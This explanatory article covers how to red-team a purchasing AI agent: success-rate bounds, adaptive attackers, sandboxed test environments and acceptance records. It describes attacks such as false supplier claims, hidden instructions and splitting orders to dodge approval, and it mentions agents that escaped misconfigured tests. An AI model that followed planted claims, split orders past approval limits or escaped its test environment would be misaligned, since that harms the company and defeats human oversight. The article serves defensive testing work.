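Some goals should have no tolerance. If the red-team agent places an £11,200 order without the required approval, one verified success should fail the purchasing agent, however many attempts it took, because the company can enforce the approval rule in code and an attacker who learns the method can reuse it. The company may have to accept some risk of overpaying because of a false claim, since code can't catch every case. If 1% of false claims succeed and each success adds £2,100 to the price, 200 dishonest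 quotes a year would cost the company £4,200 on average.

Microsoft recommends more exhaustive tests for riskier agents, such as those that can make financial transactions. IMDA's case study of Dayos, a company that automates business software, shows one way to sort a single agent's actions. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. A purchasing agent that fails on large orders could similarly go to UAT with permission to place only small ones.

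Retesting a fix requires a different calculation because the tester knows how often the stored attack used to work. If it worked half the time, there is only a 3% chance that it would fail five times in a row against an unchanged agent. If it worked 5% of the time, it must fail 59 times in a row to bring that chance below the usual 5% threshold. Twenty failures in a row would be weak evidence of a fix, since an unchanged agent would produce them 36% of the time.

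The agent must also still do its job. AWS recommends evaluating quality before and after a red-team exercise, and the company should do so again after every fix. Using the same honest orders each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the agent gets 97 of 100 orders right before a fix and 92 afterwards. If it now fails five orders that it previously got right, and no order has improved, the fix probably caused harm. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would be for the worse only once in 32 times.

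### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. A red-team agent breaks both assumptions because it uses each failure to plan its next attempt. In the three-round example earlier, nobody could have estimated the third attack's chance of success from the first two failures.

Many attempts can also cover very few kinds of attack. If the red-team agent words a hidden instruction in 300 ways and the target ignores them all, the 1% bound applies only to hidden instructions of that kind, and a false delivery claim might still work every time. If the tester instead spreads the 300 attempts evenly over the 12 cells of the attack grid described earlier, each cell gets 25 attempts and a bound of 11%.

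Attempts within a session are also related, because the target's responses depend on the attacker's earlier messages. At five attempts per session, 300 attempts make 60 sessions. If none of those sessions contains a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 4.9% per session.

A better approach is to count a whole search as one trial. The tester starts the red-team agent with an empty store, lets it attack and adapt up to 100 times, and records whether it ever reached the goal. The tester then resets everything and repeats the process. If 30 such searches all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5% per search. This calculation is valid because the searches are independent, even though the attempts within each search are not. However, it can take up to 3,000 attempts, and the resulting bound looks much less impressive.

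Even this bound covers only one attacker with one budget. A different model, better tools or a clever employee could succeed more often. The fixed template that Nasr and colleagues tried on GPT-5 Mini would have produced an excellent bound, even though their adaptive search usually beat the same model. Forrester advises companies to run attacks repeatedly and report risk as a probability, which is good advice as long as they also report which attacker they tested, because the probability applies only to that attacker.

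### A realistic environment that keeps the agents in

IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, with tools and outside connections that behave as they would in live use. It also warns against giving agents access to real systems too early. These aims conflict because an agent can do damage through the same connections that make a test realistic.

The joint trial by Google and the Singapore government shows that realistic tests can reveal problems that a simulated chatbot with short, instant replies would hide. The testers pointed a computer-use agent at real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment for safety. They could see how the agent handled slow loading, usage limits and different screen layouts, and they learned that it had trouble copying long replies accurately because it worked from screenshots.

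A simulated purchase could mislead testers in the same way. If the dummy manager approves every order within a second, the purchasing agent has no reason to split an order to meet a deadline. The simulation should therefore include managers who take a day to reply, supplier websites that time out and payments that fail halfway.

Too much realism in a test is a demonstrated risk. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which agents escaped misconfigured tests and reached the systems of real organisations. A red-team agent is a particular concern because its job is to get round restrictions, and it may not distinguish the target's restrictions from the test's own.

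Most of the realism in the purchasing agent's test can come from copies, such as a masked copy of the supplier database, an email server that stores messages without sending them, and a payment system that gives realistic replies but isn't connected to a bank. The network should block every outside address except those on a short list. Neither agent should hold a password that works on a live system, so that a mistake in the network settings doesn't also give it access to the company's accounts.

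The tester should check these barriers before the first attack. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. Here, the tester could try to email an outside address, pay a real supplier and open an unlisted website from inside the environment. If any attempt succeeds, the red teaming has to wait until the barrier is fixed.

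Some connections, such as a supplier's ordering site, may be impossible to copy. The company can test these later with the supplier's permission, a small spending limit and a person watching who can stop the agent. These tests should use ordinary orders rather than attacks, because an attack that goes wrong would affect the supplier's business.

### What acceptance testers should receive

Suppose the false delivery claim works on the first version of the purchasing agent in 120 of 300 attempts, and the red-team agent succeeds in 2 of 300 attempts to get the target to split an order. The developers then make the ordering tool read each delivery date from the supplier's own quote and add up all orders for the same purchase before checking the £10,000 limit.

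Both attacks now fail, but the agent gets only 93 of 100 honest orders right, down from 97. The tester finds that some honest suppliers write their delivery date in the covering email, so the tool can't find it in the quote and rejects them. The developers fix this in version 3. Because the agent has changed again, the tester repeats the attacks instead of carrying over the clean results from version 2.

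The acceptance testers should receive a record of this work. AWS recommends keeping scenarios, results and fixes in versioned storage, with success criteria for each scenario. For the purchasing agent, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 3, with the exact model, prompt, tools, spending limits and router settings |
| Attack goals | Overpayment through a false claim about a rival; an order from an unapproved supplier; a purchase above £10,000 without approval |
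| Attempts on version 3 | For each goal, 300 single attempts in separate sessions and 30 fresh searches of 100 attempts |
| Failures | Version 1: false claim 120 of 300, split order 2 of 300. Version 3: none |
| Fixes | Delivery dates taken from each supplier's own quote or covering email; approval limit applied to the whole purchase |
| Honest orders | 97 of 100 correct before the fixes, 93 after the first fix, 97 in version 3 |
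| Remaining risk | A supplier can lie about its own delivery time |
| Accepted by | The finance manager, for orders up to £10,000 and for three months |

The tests on version 3 come to 9,900 attempts. At $0.129 per task, the normal running cost in the earlier example, running the target would cost about $1,280. Long conversations and the red-team agent's own model would add to this, but the total is still modest compared with the cost of an expert's time for a week.

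The entry for remaining risk should name the person who accepts it. IMDA defines residual risk as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards, and asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it. The person who decides should be responsible for the money rather than the test, because a tester who accepts a risk is judging their own work. The time limit gives the company a date to reconsider the decision, and the order limit means a manager still checks larger purchases.

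Acceptance testers can use the record to avoid repeating work and decide where to look. The fix for delivery dates once caused trouble with honest suppliers, so the buyers should include quotes in several formats. They can also test whether managers notice a manipulated order. The red-team agent couldn't test this because the dummy manager in the test environment couldn't show what a busy person would do. The company could put a few such orders into the approval queue during UAT, after telling the managers that the exercise may include some. A manager who approves every order within seconds is a weak safeguard, even if the purchasing agent always asks for approval. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how long they take.

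If UAT leads to a version 4, the record no longer describes the agent the company plans to release. The tester should then repeat the attacks and the honest orders, and the finance manager should sign again only after seeing the new results.
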